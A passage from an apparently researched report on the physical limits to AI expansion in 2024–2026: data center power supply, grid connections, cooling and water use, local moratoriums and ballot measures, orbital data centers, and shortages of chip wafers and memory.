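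A data center with its own power plant can skip the connection queue. Engineers call this power "behind the meter" because it never passes through the utility's meter. Patel expects it to supply about half of the capacity companies add toward the end of the decade. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, which is 13 to 23 percent of the 120 GW it expects data centers to add.

On-site power plants need proportionally more spare capacity than a large grid because they have to cover breakdowns and maintenance alone. On a large grid, thousands of plants share the load, so the failure of one makes little difference. The grid operator PJM plans for about 20 percent more capacity than its peak demand. The IEA calculates that on-site plants need 30 to 70 percent extra, so a 1 GW data center with 100 MW generators would need 13 to 17 of them instead of ten.

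A data center's power use is also unusually uneven. Thousands of chips start and stop work together, so it can swing by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. Gas generators can't adjust that quickly, so sites add batteries. The IEA thinks data centers could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

At Patel's prices, 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators would cost roughly $2 billion to $6 billion, which one company can afford for a $38 billion data center. The extra generators are a bigger problem for the industry as a whole, because every spare unit takes up factory capacity that could have supplied another site. In on-site plants, 100 GW of generators would support only 59 to 77 GW of data centers, compared with about 83 GW on a shared grid with PJM's margin.

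Most of the on-site plants are still only proposals. In April 2026, developers had proposed about 70 GW, but only 5.6 GW was under construction, nearly all of it in the United States. By November, about 180 GW was planned or under construction there, according to Tom's Hardware. Owners of gas plants also risk fuel shocks, such as those from the war in Iran.

Amazon's projects show why companies are turning to new power plants. Amazon began building its New Carlisle data center site in spring 2024, and the site passed 1 GW two years later without new power plants or high-voltage lines because the area had spare grid capacity from the coal era. Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers* reports that Amazon prefers such sites but finds them increasingly hard to find. Utilities and independent companies are now building 17.5 GW of gas plants to serve Amazon,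 some on the grid and some at its sites. One of them, the 4.5 GW Homer City plant in Pennsylvania, has secured its seven turbines, and its developers expect the first to produce power in 2027.

### Flexible demand

Data centers can also get around the connection queue by using the grid's spare capacity outside peak hours. If a data center agrees to cut its use during the few hours when the grid is short of power, the utility can connect it without building new plants for those hours. A Duke University study concluded that US grids could take on roughly 100 GW of new data centers this way, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations. That is more than all US data centers use today.

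The cost to the data center would be small. If a 1 GW site had to shut down completely for 22 hours a year, or 0.25 percent of the time, it would lose about $21 million of the roughly $8.5 billion its owner needs to earn each year to cover its costs. At $100 per kilowatt-hour, enough batteries to avoid the interruptions would cost at least $2.2 billion if the 22 hours came all at once, but $400 million if no interruption lasted more than four hours.

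Cutting only part of a data center's power use may also be enough to relieve the grid. Nvidia took part in a test in which a data center reduced its power use by 25 percent while the grid was under stress, according to S&P Global. Companies can usually slow or pause training. Inference is less flexible because customers are waiting for answers, though a company can send some requests to a data center in another region.

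The estimate of 100 GW has weaknesses. It adds up the spare capacity of whole regional grids, but a particular site may still depend on a local line that is already full. The spare capacity also shrinks as companies use it, because each new data center raises demand whenever it isn't cutting back, so the interruptions become longer and more frequent. Grid operators must also be sure that a data center will cut its use when they ask. Patel, who thinks the untapped capacity could reach 200 GW, concedes that the regulations are difficult.

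Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* argues that shortages of power lines, transformers and turbines will probably persist even after successful deregulation, and that flexible demand could help in the meantime. The IEA recommends that utilities offer faster connections to data centers that accept interruptions.

### Training at several sites

A developer can also divide a training run among data centers on different grids. In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI described how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would need a little over 0.8 GW, which is closer to the spare capacity a local grid may have.

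Splitting a training run across sites helps only with local shortages, since the run uses about the same total power wherever the chips are. It does little for inference, which companies already spread over many sites. Using a dozen sites also means waiting in a dozen connection queues, and each site's 0.8 GW is still nearly as much as New Carlisle's.

Sevilla and Troynikov expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they resorted to this kind of training, and the record so far supports them. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would grow from 1.1 GW in May 2026 to 6 GW by about the middle of 2028. Pilz and colleagues had expected limits on single sites to push developers toward distributed training, but those limits have risen almost as quickly as developers needed.

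### Who pays for the grid

New data centers can lower or raise other customers' bills. Suppose a utility spends $10 billion a year on its plants and lines and sells 100 TWh, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A group of data centers then buys another 20 TWh. If the utility can serve them for an extra $1 billion a year, the cost falls to 9.2 cents. If it needs an extra $3 billion, the cost rises to 10.8 cents, unless the data centers pay the difference.

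New Carlisle is an example of the cheaper case. It needed little new equipment, and Amazon's payments helped the utility cut a typical household's bill by $100 a year. Webster and Willey found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices across the United States had generally fallen, or risen less, in states where demand grew quickly. The IEA's November report found no clear relationship so far between data center growth and electricity prices.

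That evidence comes largely from years when grids had spare capacity. As that capacity runs out, more projects will resemble the expensive case. Cause and effect may also be reversed, because companies prefer to build where electricity is cheap.

Webster and Willey recommend that whoever benefits from a grid upgrade pay for it. AI companies can afford this. If upgrades cost $2 billion per gigawatt, paying for them adds about $260 million per gigawatt, or 3 percent, to a site's annual running cost. A bigger difficulty is that data centers can fill up slowly or ask for larger connections than they need. Power plants last for decades, so if a data center closes early or never uses its full share, other customers may have to cover the remaining cost.

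Regulators normally check that a power plant is needed before they approve it, which takes time. In 2024, a new Mississippi law exempted Amazon's supply contract from review and allowed the utility to build plants and lines without first showing that they were needed. This saves time but gives other customers less protection against higher bills, which could add to the local opposition that already delays some projects.

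### The United States and China

China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. This comparison somewhat overstates China's lead, because 83 percent of its new capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce well below their full capacity. But China's new coal and gas plants alone added 54 GW, more than the United States added from all sources.

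China also has an advantage in transmission. According to the Washington Post article, China can build a line in under five years, and from 2014 to 2021 it built 80 times as much transmission capacity between regions as the United States did. After visiting China's AI centers in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma told Fortune that people there considered energy a "solved problem".

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). China had abundant power but was short of advanced chips, which US export controls restrict. If electricity had been the main limit on AI everywhere, China should have had a much larger share of the clusters. American companies had the chips and found enough power for most of them, though sometimes late. China's ability to build power supply faster will matter more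 if it can get more chips or if the United States runs out of ways to power data centers without relying on its grid.

### A delay or a lasting cap

Most of the evidence from 2024 to 2026 concerns delays, which affect growth differently from a lasting cap. If AI capacity is doubling every year and each new site then has to wait six months for power, capacity at any given date is about 29 percent lower than it would have been, but it still doubles every year. Growth slows only if the wait keeps getting longer. If the wait lengthens by two months each year, capacity takes 14 months to double instead of 12. Under a lasting cap, the gigawatts companies add each year would stop rising however much they spent.

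The number of idle chips should also help show whether power is the main limit. If Amazon's racks spend a few months in a warehouse and then go into service, the stock will level off. If $3 billion of new racks arrived every month and none left, the stock would grow by $36 billion, or about 1.4 GW, in a year. Companies that saw no way to power their chips would eventually cancel orders or resell them, and uninstalled chips would get cheaper while the rent for running ones stayed high. High rents alone would not show a power shortage, since a chip shortage can also raise them. In March 2026 Patel reported new H100 contracts at up to $2.40 an hour and considered chips the main limit.

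If companies have far more than 27 GW of on-site gas power running by 2030, Patel's forecast will have been more accurate than the IEA's. If turbines still take five years to arrive then and most of the proposed plants remain unbuilt, the shortage will have lasted long enough to slow the industry's growth.

In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026) argues that electricity supply will limit AI's growth in the 2030s. US AI data centers are projected to grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, and another tenfold increase would bring them to 500 GW by 2035. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, says they would then use more electricity than all US customers buy today. That is true if the data centers run at close to full load. At Epoch AI's figure for average utilization, they would use about 3,500 TWh a year, slightly less than the 3,805 TWh the whole country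 used in 2021.

However, the starting figure is too low. If at least half of the world's 30 GW at the end of 2025 was in the United States, growth to 50 GW by 2030 would be little more than threefold, and growth by the same factor over the next five years would lead to about 170 GW in 2035. The 2030 figure of 50 GW may also be too low, since Anthropic expected the US AI industry to need at least that much by 2028.

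Even 170 GW would use about 1,200 TWh a year, nearly a third of what the country used in 2021. Engines and flexible connections can be ready within a few years, but a transmission line that takes ten years to plan and build has to enter planning in 2026 to carry power in 2036. Utilities would have to commit to such lines long before they know whether the data centers will be built.

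## 2024–2026: Cooling, water, land and local consent

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat that it has to remove, because chips store almost no energy and send out very little as signals. Since Dennard scaling ended, chips have produced more and more heat per unit of area, and AI companies have also packed them closer together.

### From air to liquid

The amount of coolant a rack needs depends on how much heat each kilogram of coolant can carry:

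flow = heat ÷ (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree. For a 150-kilowatt rack cooled by air that warms by 15 °C on its way through:

150,000 W ÷ (1.2 kg/m³ × 1,005 J/kg·°C × 15 °C) ≈ 8.3 cubic meters a second

Water that warms by only 10 °C can do the same job at 3.6 liters a second, less than a two-thousandth of the volume.

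An airflow of eight cubic meters a second would replace the air in a small bedroom every four seconds, and all of it would have to pass through the gaps in a single rack. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the flow, so doubling the airflow through the same gaps takes about eight times the power. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at about 20–30 kilowatts per rack.

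AI racks are now far above that limit. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027. The Los Angeles Times reports that racks have gone from 8 GPUs to 72, and that a 72-GPU rack needs around 150 kilowatts. Racks with Nvidia's Rubin chips will eventually need about 300 kilowatts, and the industry is preparing for designs close to 1 megawatt. Cooling a 1-megawatt rack would take 55 cubic meters of air or 24 liters of water per second.

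AI chips are packed closely together, which makes them harder to cool, because they constantly exchange data while working on a large model. Short copper cables inside a rack carry that data with less power than the optical links between racks.

Dense racks also need very large electric currents. A 1-megawatt rack would draw about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts, a common level inside today's AI racks, but 1,250 at 800 volts. Losses in a wire rise with the square of the current, so the same copper would waste about 220 times less power at the higher voltage. This is why Nvidia and its suppliers are developing 800-volt direct-current systems.

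IBM had used liquid cooling in mainframes in the 1960s, so manufacturers could adopt it fairly quickly once air cooling was no longer enough. The heat limit changed the design of AI hardware more than it slowed production. It did make older buildings less useful, because their owners have to install pipes and pumps before they can use the newest racks. They may also need stronger floors, since one rack can weigh more than a pickup truck.

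### Where a site's power goes

Engineers measure a data center's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which Smith and colleagues define as the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses.

Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40 percent of the power at a leading AI data center, while Nvidia says that about 30 percent of the power entering data centers is not used for AI. Both can be right, because much of the remaining power goes to the rest of the servers and to other computing equipment. Epoch AI multiplies GPU power by 1.53 to include the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by 1.4 for the building, so each watt of GPU power requires 2.44 watts in total.

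| Use at peak operation | Share of site power |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers, such as ordinary processors | 22% |
| Network switches and other computing equipment | 9% |
| Cooling, electrical losses and lighting | 29% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Nvidia's 30 percent corresponds to the last row. The middle two rows also serve AI, since GPUs can't do much without data and instructions.

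Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 is the ratio of a data center's total power to the power used for computing at peak load. The yearly average is usually lower, but the peak matters more to a company that is short of power, because its grid connection has to cover the peak. Cutting the peak ratio from 1.4 to 1.2 would raise the power available for computing on a 1 GW connection from 714 to 833 MW, a gain of 17 percent.

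PUE can also mislead by rising when a site saves power. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment, so replacing them with liquid cooling reduces the denominator. If a site uses 100 megawatts for computing and 20 for overhead, its PUE is 1.20. Removing 8 megawatts of server fans raises the PUE to 1.22.

### Water as a substitute for power

Even if the liquid in the racks circulates in a closed loop, the site may evaporate other water to release the heat outdoors. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so removing a kilowatt-hour of heat this way takes about 1.5 liters. A site that ran constantly at 1 GW and removed all its heat this way would use about 36 million liters (9.5 million gallons) a day.

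Dry cooling uses fans to blow outside air over a radiator. It takes almost no water, but on hot days the fans have to work harder and the site may also need refrigeration. In *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026), a simulated dry-cooled site has an average PUE below 1.05 over the year but often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours. These periods can last 5 to 12 hours a day for several months. Google has reported that evaporating water can cut the peak PUE of a site in Central Europe from 1.35 to 1.10. With a 100-megawatt connection, that would leave 91 megawatts for computing instead of 74.

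Ren and colleagues propose ComputeAmp, a system that would keep a site below its power limit by choosing each hour between evaporating water, discharging batteries and slowing the computers. It would minimize a weighted sum of water use, battery wear and lost computing. In a drought, the operator would raise the weight on water use until the system stopped using water.

Ren and colleagues simulated a data center in Austin, Texas, during the summer of 2023, with computing equipment that drew up to 98.6 megawatts. Above 35 °C, dry cooling with refrigeration gave a PUE (total power divided by computing power) of 1.18, so the site could need 116 megawatts. Evaporative cooling kept the ratio near 1.05 and the peak near 104 megawatts, which would keep the site under a limit of 105 megawatts. Without evaporation, a typical 25-megawatt-hour backup battery could cover the excess for only about two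 hours at full load. They also found that a water tank filled in advance could greatly reduce the site's peak demand on the local water system. These results depend on idealized cooling equipment, and the researchers present them only as an illustration.

They also estimate that evaporative cooling at every US data center built after 2023 could free 10 to 30 GW for computing by 2030, enough for 15 to 45 million H100s. This estimate assumes all those sites would otherwise use dry cooling, so the gain over what companies will actually build is smaller. The chip count is also about double what it should be, because it allows only about 670 watts per H100 and leaves out most of the power for the rest of the server and the network.

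A company that controls its own computers can also install enough chips for a PUE of 1.05 and slow them by 9 percent whenever the PUE reaches 1.15. If that happens for eight hours a day over four months, the company loses only about 1 percent of its yearly computing. Water is therefore less essential to a hyperscaler than it would seem from the peak figures. It is more valuable to landlords who rent out data center space, because they can't slow their tenants' servers.

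Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters of water in 2023, or about 0.1 percent of the water that US public systems supply. That is 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity the sites used, about a quarter of what they would have consumed if evaporation had removed all their heat. Measured figures from individual companies are similarly low. Microsoft, for example, reported 0.30 liters per kilowatt-hour for its 2024 fiscal year. Generating electricity for US data centers used about twelve times as much water as the sites themselves did, much of it through evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Dry cooling can therefore shift some water use to power plants, because it requires more electricity.

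But data centers can use a much larger share of the water in a small town than they do nationally. City records showed that Google's data centers took more than a quarter of the water used in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021. A site may also need most of its water in the hot weeks when residents water their gardens, and the local pipes and treatment plant have to handle that peak.

The price of water rarely stops a project. At $5 per thousand gallons, water for the 1 GW site above would cost about $17 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the site's yearly cost. Its owner could easily outbid farmers and households, which is partly why residents want rules. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports that a Fort Worth city commission recommended that data centers use closed-loop cooling without evaporation. Such a rule saves local water but raises electricity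 demand on hot afternoons, when the Texas grid is often under the most strain.

### Land

The United States has plenty of land for data centers. Amazon's New Carlisle campus covers about 1,200 acres, or 5 square kilometers, for a planned 2.2 GW. At that density, 100 GW would take up about 220 square kilometers, less than a tenth of Rhode Island. Even at $100,000 an acre, the campus's land would have cost $120 million, less than 0.2% of the roughly $84 billion it costs to build 2.2 GW of data centers.

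Suitable land is much scarcer because it needs power, fiber-optic connections and a local government that will allow the project. Most US cities and counties divide their land into zones with permitted uses, so a developer who buys farmland usually has to ask elected officials to rezone it for industry. Residents can speak at the hearings, sue, or in some places force a public vote.

These disputes are moving to places with little experience of the industry. According to Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026), 87 percent of existing US data centers are in urban areas, but two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas, and 39 percent of all planned ones are in counties that have none yet. In the summer of 2026, six in ten adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area, and only 7 percent said they would be very or extremely comfortable.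 Between January and August, the share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30 to 49 percent. People who lived near a data center held similar views to those who did not.

Residents object to noise, water use, the loss of farmland and air pollution from generators, and many blame data centers for higher electricity bills. Some object mainly to how the decisions are made. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from xAI's data center and the lack of public oversight. They wanted a say in whether such a facility could be built near them, a demand that technical fixes such as quieter fans can't meet.

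Developers reply that data centers bring construction work and tax revenue, and that a state that blocks them will lose investment to its neighbors. In Illinois, where legislators have been negotiating a bill to regulate the sites' water and energy use, the industry says it already pays into funds for local communities, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction*. But in Pew's survey, only about a fifth to a quarter of adults thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs or tax revenue, and similar shares thought they were mostly bad.

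Developers could afford to offer much more. One percent of the construction cost of a 1 GW site is $380 million, or $38,000 per person in a town of 10,000. But no single owner can sell a town's consent, and residents who would hear the noise don't necessarily benefit from a payment to the town. Even a generous offer can fail if people don't trust the company to keep its promises.

### State and local pauses

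The usual local response is a moratorium, a temporary stop on new applications or permits while officials write rules. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to impose one, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). The terms vary widely. Denton, Texas, adopted a 90-day pause. The council in Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 30, 2027, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

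On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause on permits for large data centers. The order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Projects that need only local permits can go ahead, as can those whose state applications were complete before the order. The order is therefore narrower than AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) suggested when it reported that no large data centers could be built in the state for up to a year. The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental review, which Governor Kathy Hochul expects to take about a year, but the order has no fixed end date.

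The order also directs state agencies to study how data centers could pay for grid upgrades and to help towns negotiate for benefits such as local hiring, and these measures may outlast the pause. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, which sets a threshold of 20 megawatts for large data centers. The bill also adds renewable energy and labor requirements, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill as of November 23, according to WXXI News's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

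New York had only 6 planned data centers in February, while Virginia had 287 and Texas had 170, so a pause in Texas could slow the industry far more than one in New York. Governor Greg Abbott paused a group of large grid connections in Texas in August. On September 21 he told state agencies to stop approving data centers until the grid operator had audited the projects, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, described this as the latest of several steps to slow development before the November election. Two weeks after the election, the state's environmental regulators had resumed their reviews, AP reported in *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The permit halt had lasted about eight weeks, while a grid connection can take years.

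Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked one in a town that had lost its mill.

### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them. Capital B wrote that voters had banned construction or halted all planned facilities in every case but one, but *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports a wider range of results.

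| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers | 12 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| New rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Voters refused to rezone land, allow data centers on it or uphold negotiating terms | 6 |
| Nonbinding vote against data centers | 9 |

Half of the 40 results were bans or pauses, and almost a quarter had no legal force. Many of the measures apply only to large projects, with 25 megawatts as a typical threshold, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. A 25-megawatt cap still excludes any site large enough for a leading AI developer's main training cluster. State law often protects projects that are already approved, so the measures mostly affect later ones.

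Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so 40 out of 41 overstates how often a typical town would vote against a data center. But spending by technology companies and their allies did not change the outcome, even though Data Center Resistance, an activist group, estimates that they outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

### How much capacity the restrictions delay

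In October 2026, SemiAnalysis checked the projects in areas covered by more than 300 local moratoriums. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that these areas had about 21 GW of planned data centers, but that the moratoriums were likely to delay only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW. Most of the others already had the relevant permits, were outside the restricted area, or would not need approval until the moratorium had ended.

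The delayed projects equal about 6 percent of the 38 GW of US data centers that SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027. That forecast looks very optimistic next to the IEA's estimate that the whole world will add 120 GW by 2030. If only 20 GW opened, the share would still be modest, at about 12 percent.

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), the same firm had traced the cancellation claim to a Bloomberg article about shortages of electrical parts and argued for checking each project's filings instead. Checking filings is better than counting moratoriums, but it can miss projects that companies abandon early or never propose. In Prosper, Texas, for example, a developer withdrew its plans hours before the town council was due to discuss them. The audit also left out the Texas permit halt and came before the November votes.

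Local opposition has delayed little of the capacity due by 2027. It could matter more for sites opening around 2030, since developers are choosing many of those now. Developers can go to another county or state as long as enough places remain willing, but the best sites have both local consent and spare power, and each refusal leaves fewer of them. Restrictions also limit competition, which makes existing data centers more valuable and helps companies that built early.

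### Data centers in orbit

Some companies propose putting data centers in space to avoid neighbors, water systems and grid queues. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, solar panels are in sunlight nearly all the time. Google estimates that a panel there can produce up to eight times as much energy per year as one on the ground.

Heat is harder to remove in space because there is no air or water to carry it away. A satellite can only radiate it. For a flat radiator that emits from both sides:

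heat per square meter = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²·K⁴), and T is the temperature in kelvins. Emissivity measures how well the surface radiates, and is about 0.9 for a good coating. At 300 K, or 27 °C, the result is about 0.83 kilowatts. A gigawatt would need 1.2 square kilometers of radiator, and somewhat more in practice because the radiator also absorbs heat from the Earth. At 350 K each square meter sheds almost twice as much heat, but the chips have to run hotter.

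These areas are large but don't rule out the idea. Solar panels that turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity would need about 2.9 square kilometers to supply the same gigawatt, more than twice the area of the radiators. A company could divide the work among thousands of satellites. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of computers would need about 120 square meters of radiator, less than half a tennis court.

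Cost is a bigger obstacle. Electricity accounts for only 7 percent of the yearly cost of a data center on the ground, so free sunlight saves little. An orbital site avoids about $2.2 billion a year per gigawatt in spending on electricity, the building and its equipment. If satellites lose value as fast as servers do, at 24 percent of their price a year, that saving would justify spending about $9 billion per gigawatt on everything except the servers.

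At 20 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt, roughly the ratio for SpaceX's Starlink satellites, a gigawatt would weigh 20,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $60 billion at $3,000 a kilogram, about what a Falcon 9 launch costs today, but only $4 billion at $200 a kilogram. Google thinks launch prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s. Even then, the satellites would have to cost no more than $250 a kilogram to build, well below the current price.

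Other difficulties are hard to price. Technicians can't easily replace a failed chip in orbit, and radiation can corrupt data or damage memory. Training a large model would also require very fast laser links between satellites flying close together. Inference is easier to divide among separate satellites, if each one can hold the whole model.

Current projects are tiny by comparison. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025, and Google and the satellite company Planet plan to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In China, ADA Space launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 computing satellites in May 2025. But in January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites, and Elon Musk predicted that space would become the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years.

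Musk's prediction would require launch and satellite costs to fall many times faster than Google expects. Orbital data centers could still become worthwhile at a higher cost if companies had chips they could not power on Earth, since an idle gigawatt of servers loses over $6 billion a year. Moving data centers to orbit would not relieve a chip shortage.

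## 2023–2026: Shortages of packaging, wafers and memory

In 2023, before electricity became the most common limit on AI companies, advanced packaging was the scarcest step in making AI hardware. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, connects the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through a thin sheet of silicon with thousands of fine wires. TSMC could make more AI processors by using wafers that would otherwise have gone to phone makers. It could not reassign packaging lines in the same way, because few earlier products had needed CoWoS.

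Packaging could still grow fairly quickly, because it is much simpler than making the chips. Its wires are far coarser than the parts of a transistor, so it needs no EUV tools. Other companies can also do some of the work. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) notes that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200 chips bound for China, and that Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's alternative to CoWoS for some of their chips.

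By March 2026 wafers had become harder to get than packaging. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis note that TSMC gains nothing from packaging lines that have no chips to package. But in September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that packaging was still in short supply, along with TSMC's two most advanced types of wafer.

### TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers

TSMC's 3-nanometer process went into use in 2023, mainly for phones and PCs. The name refers to a generation of technology and no longer to the size of any part. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and many more of Google's TPUs all needed the process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

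Phones take about 437,000 of the 3-nanometer wafers in 2026, which is at most 40 percent of the total, so AI gets at least 640,000. Patel of SemiAnalysis says that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers, so AI's share would be enough for at least 11 GW. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their wafers, AI companies could build about 2 GW more, provided they could also get the memory.

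TSMC can't add machines because it has no clean-room space for them. Clean rooms are hard to build. According to Patel, the ventilation replaces all the air every three seconds. Packaging lines also need clean rooms, but with much less strict requirements. TSMC's capital expenditure didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, so most of the new clean-room space will open in 2027 or later.

TSMC has found some extra capacity in the meantime by running its 3-nanometer lines beyond their rated output, moving some steps to other fabs and converting equipment from the older 5-nanometer process. Apple is also moving its phone chips to the newer 2-nanometer process, which frees some 3-nanometer wafers. The 3-nanometer process accounted for 25 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 33 percent in the third, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026).

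New fabs will take longer. TSMC plans $60–64 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC's second Arizona fab should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028. These dates fit the expectation of Chiam and colleagues in March that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for two years.

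While supply is short, ordering early matters as much as having money. Patel says Nvidia committed to large orders well before Google and Amazon did. When Google asked for more wafers for 2026, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 percent more.

### Why AI uses so much memory capacity

AI chips use HBM because it delivers data much faster than ordinary memory, or DRAM. A processor exchanges data with its memory through connections along its edges, where space is limited. Patel compares the two types over the same 11 to 13 millimeters of edge:

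HBM4: 2,048 connections × 10 billion transfers a second ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2,560 gigabytes a second

Ordinary DRAM: 128 connections × 8 billion transfers a second ÷ 8 = 128 gigabytes a second

With ordinary memory, an AI processor would spend much of its time waiting for data, although some designs can work with less or slower memory.

HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM because the chips in a stack need room for the connections that run through them, and a single faulty layer can spoil the whole stack. Chiam and colleagues expect a ratio near the top of that range for HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. A memory maker that moves 12 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM produces only as much memory as three or four of those wafers would have yielded as DRAM.

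The same ratio limits how much AI companies gain when people buy fewer phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent cut in consumer devices would free 7 percent of the world's DRAM, equal in bits to about 80 percent of the HBM that AI will need in 2026. But if memory makers used those wafers for HBM, they would meet only 20 to 27 percent of that demand.

AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. Each main processor in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation. By March 2026, ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM, so memory makers no longer had a clear reason to shift more wafers to HBM. To change that, AI companies would have to offer higher prices for HBM.

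Memory now takes up a large part of AI companies' budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will account for 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. The South Korean brokerage KB Securities estimates that memory's share of AI infrastructure spending will rise from 14 percent in 2025 to 40 percent in 2026 and 57 percent in 2027 (Kim, 2026, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*).

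TrendForce also expects total capital expenditure to rise by 50 percent in 2027. For every $100 the cloud companies spend in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027. Spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102, and spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48. By KB Securities' figures, other spending would grow by about 15 percent, but memory would still account for most of the increase in total spending.

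Memory makes up much more of the cost of AI than electricity, which is only a small part. If memory is 47 percent of the purchase cost of equipment and doubles in price, the same equipment costs 47 percent more. AI companies can still outbid phone makers for memory, but each dollar they spend buys much less computing.

### Phones and computers

According to Patel, an iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of DRAM, which cost Apple up to $50 at the old price of $3–4 a gigabyte and nearly $150 at the March 2026 price of about $12. Flash storage had also become more expensive, and Patel put the combined increase at around $150 per phone.

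The same price increase affects cheap phones more. It would add about $50 to the cost of making a $150 phone with 6 gigabytes of DRAM, or a third of the selling price. The maker would have to charge much more, install less memory or stop selling the phone. Patel reported that Xiaomi and Oppo were cutting their production of cheap and mid-range phones by half.

He expected world smartphone sales to fall 27 percent in 2026, from about 1.1 billion to 800 million, and then to 500–600 million in 2027. This looks too pessimistic, since his own firm's main forecast, which Chiam and colleagues published the same month, was a 10 to 15 percent drop in consumer device shipments.

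Maruccia reports in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* that some computer makers have reduced the performance of their products and that Micron has closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand. The growth of AI therefore makes devices more expensive or worse, even for people who never use AI.

### Prices and supply in 2027 and 2028

Memory prices are still rising, but more slowly. SK hynix, one of the three large memory makers, raised its average DRAM price by a little under 30 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). For the fourth quarter, TrendForce expects contract prices to rise 10–15 percent for ordinary DRAM and 15–20 percent for flash storage, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

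EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise 5–10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8 percent in the second and 0–5 percent in each of the last two. Together, these increases would raise prices by 8 to 31 percent over the year.

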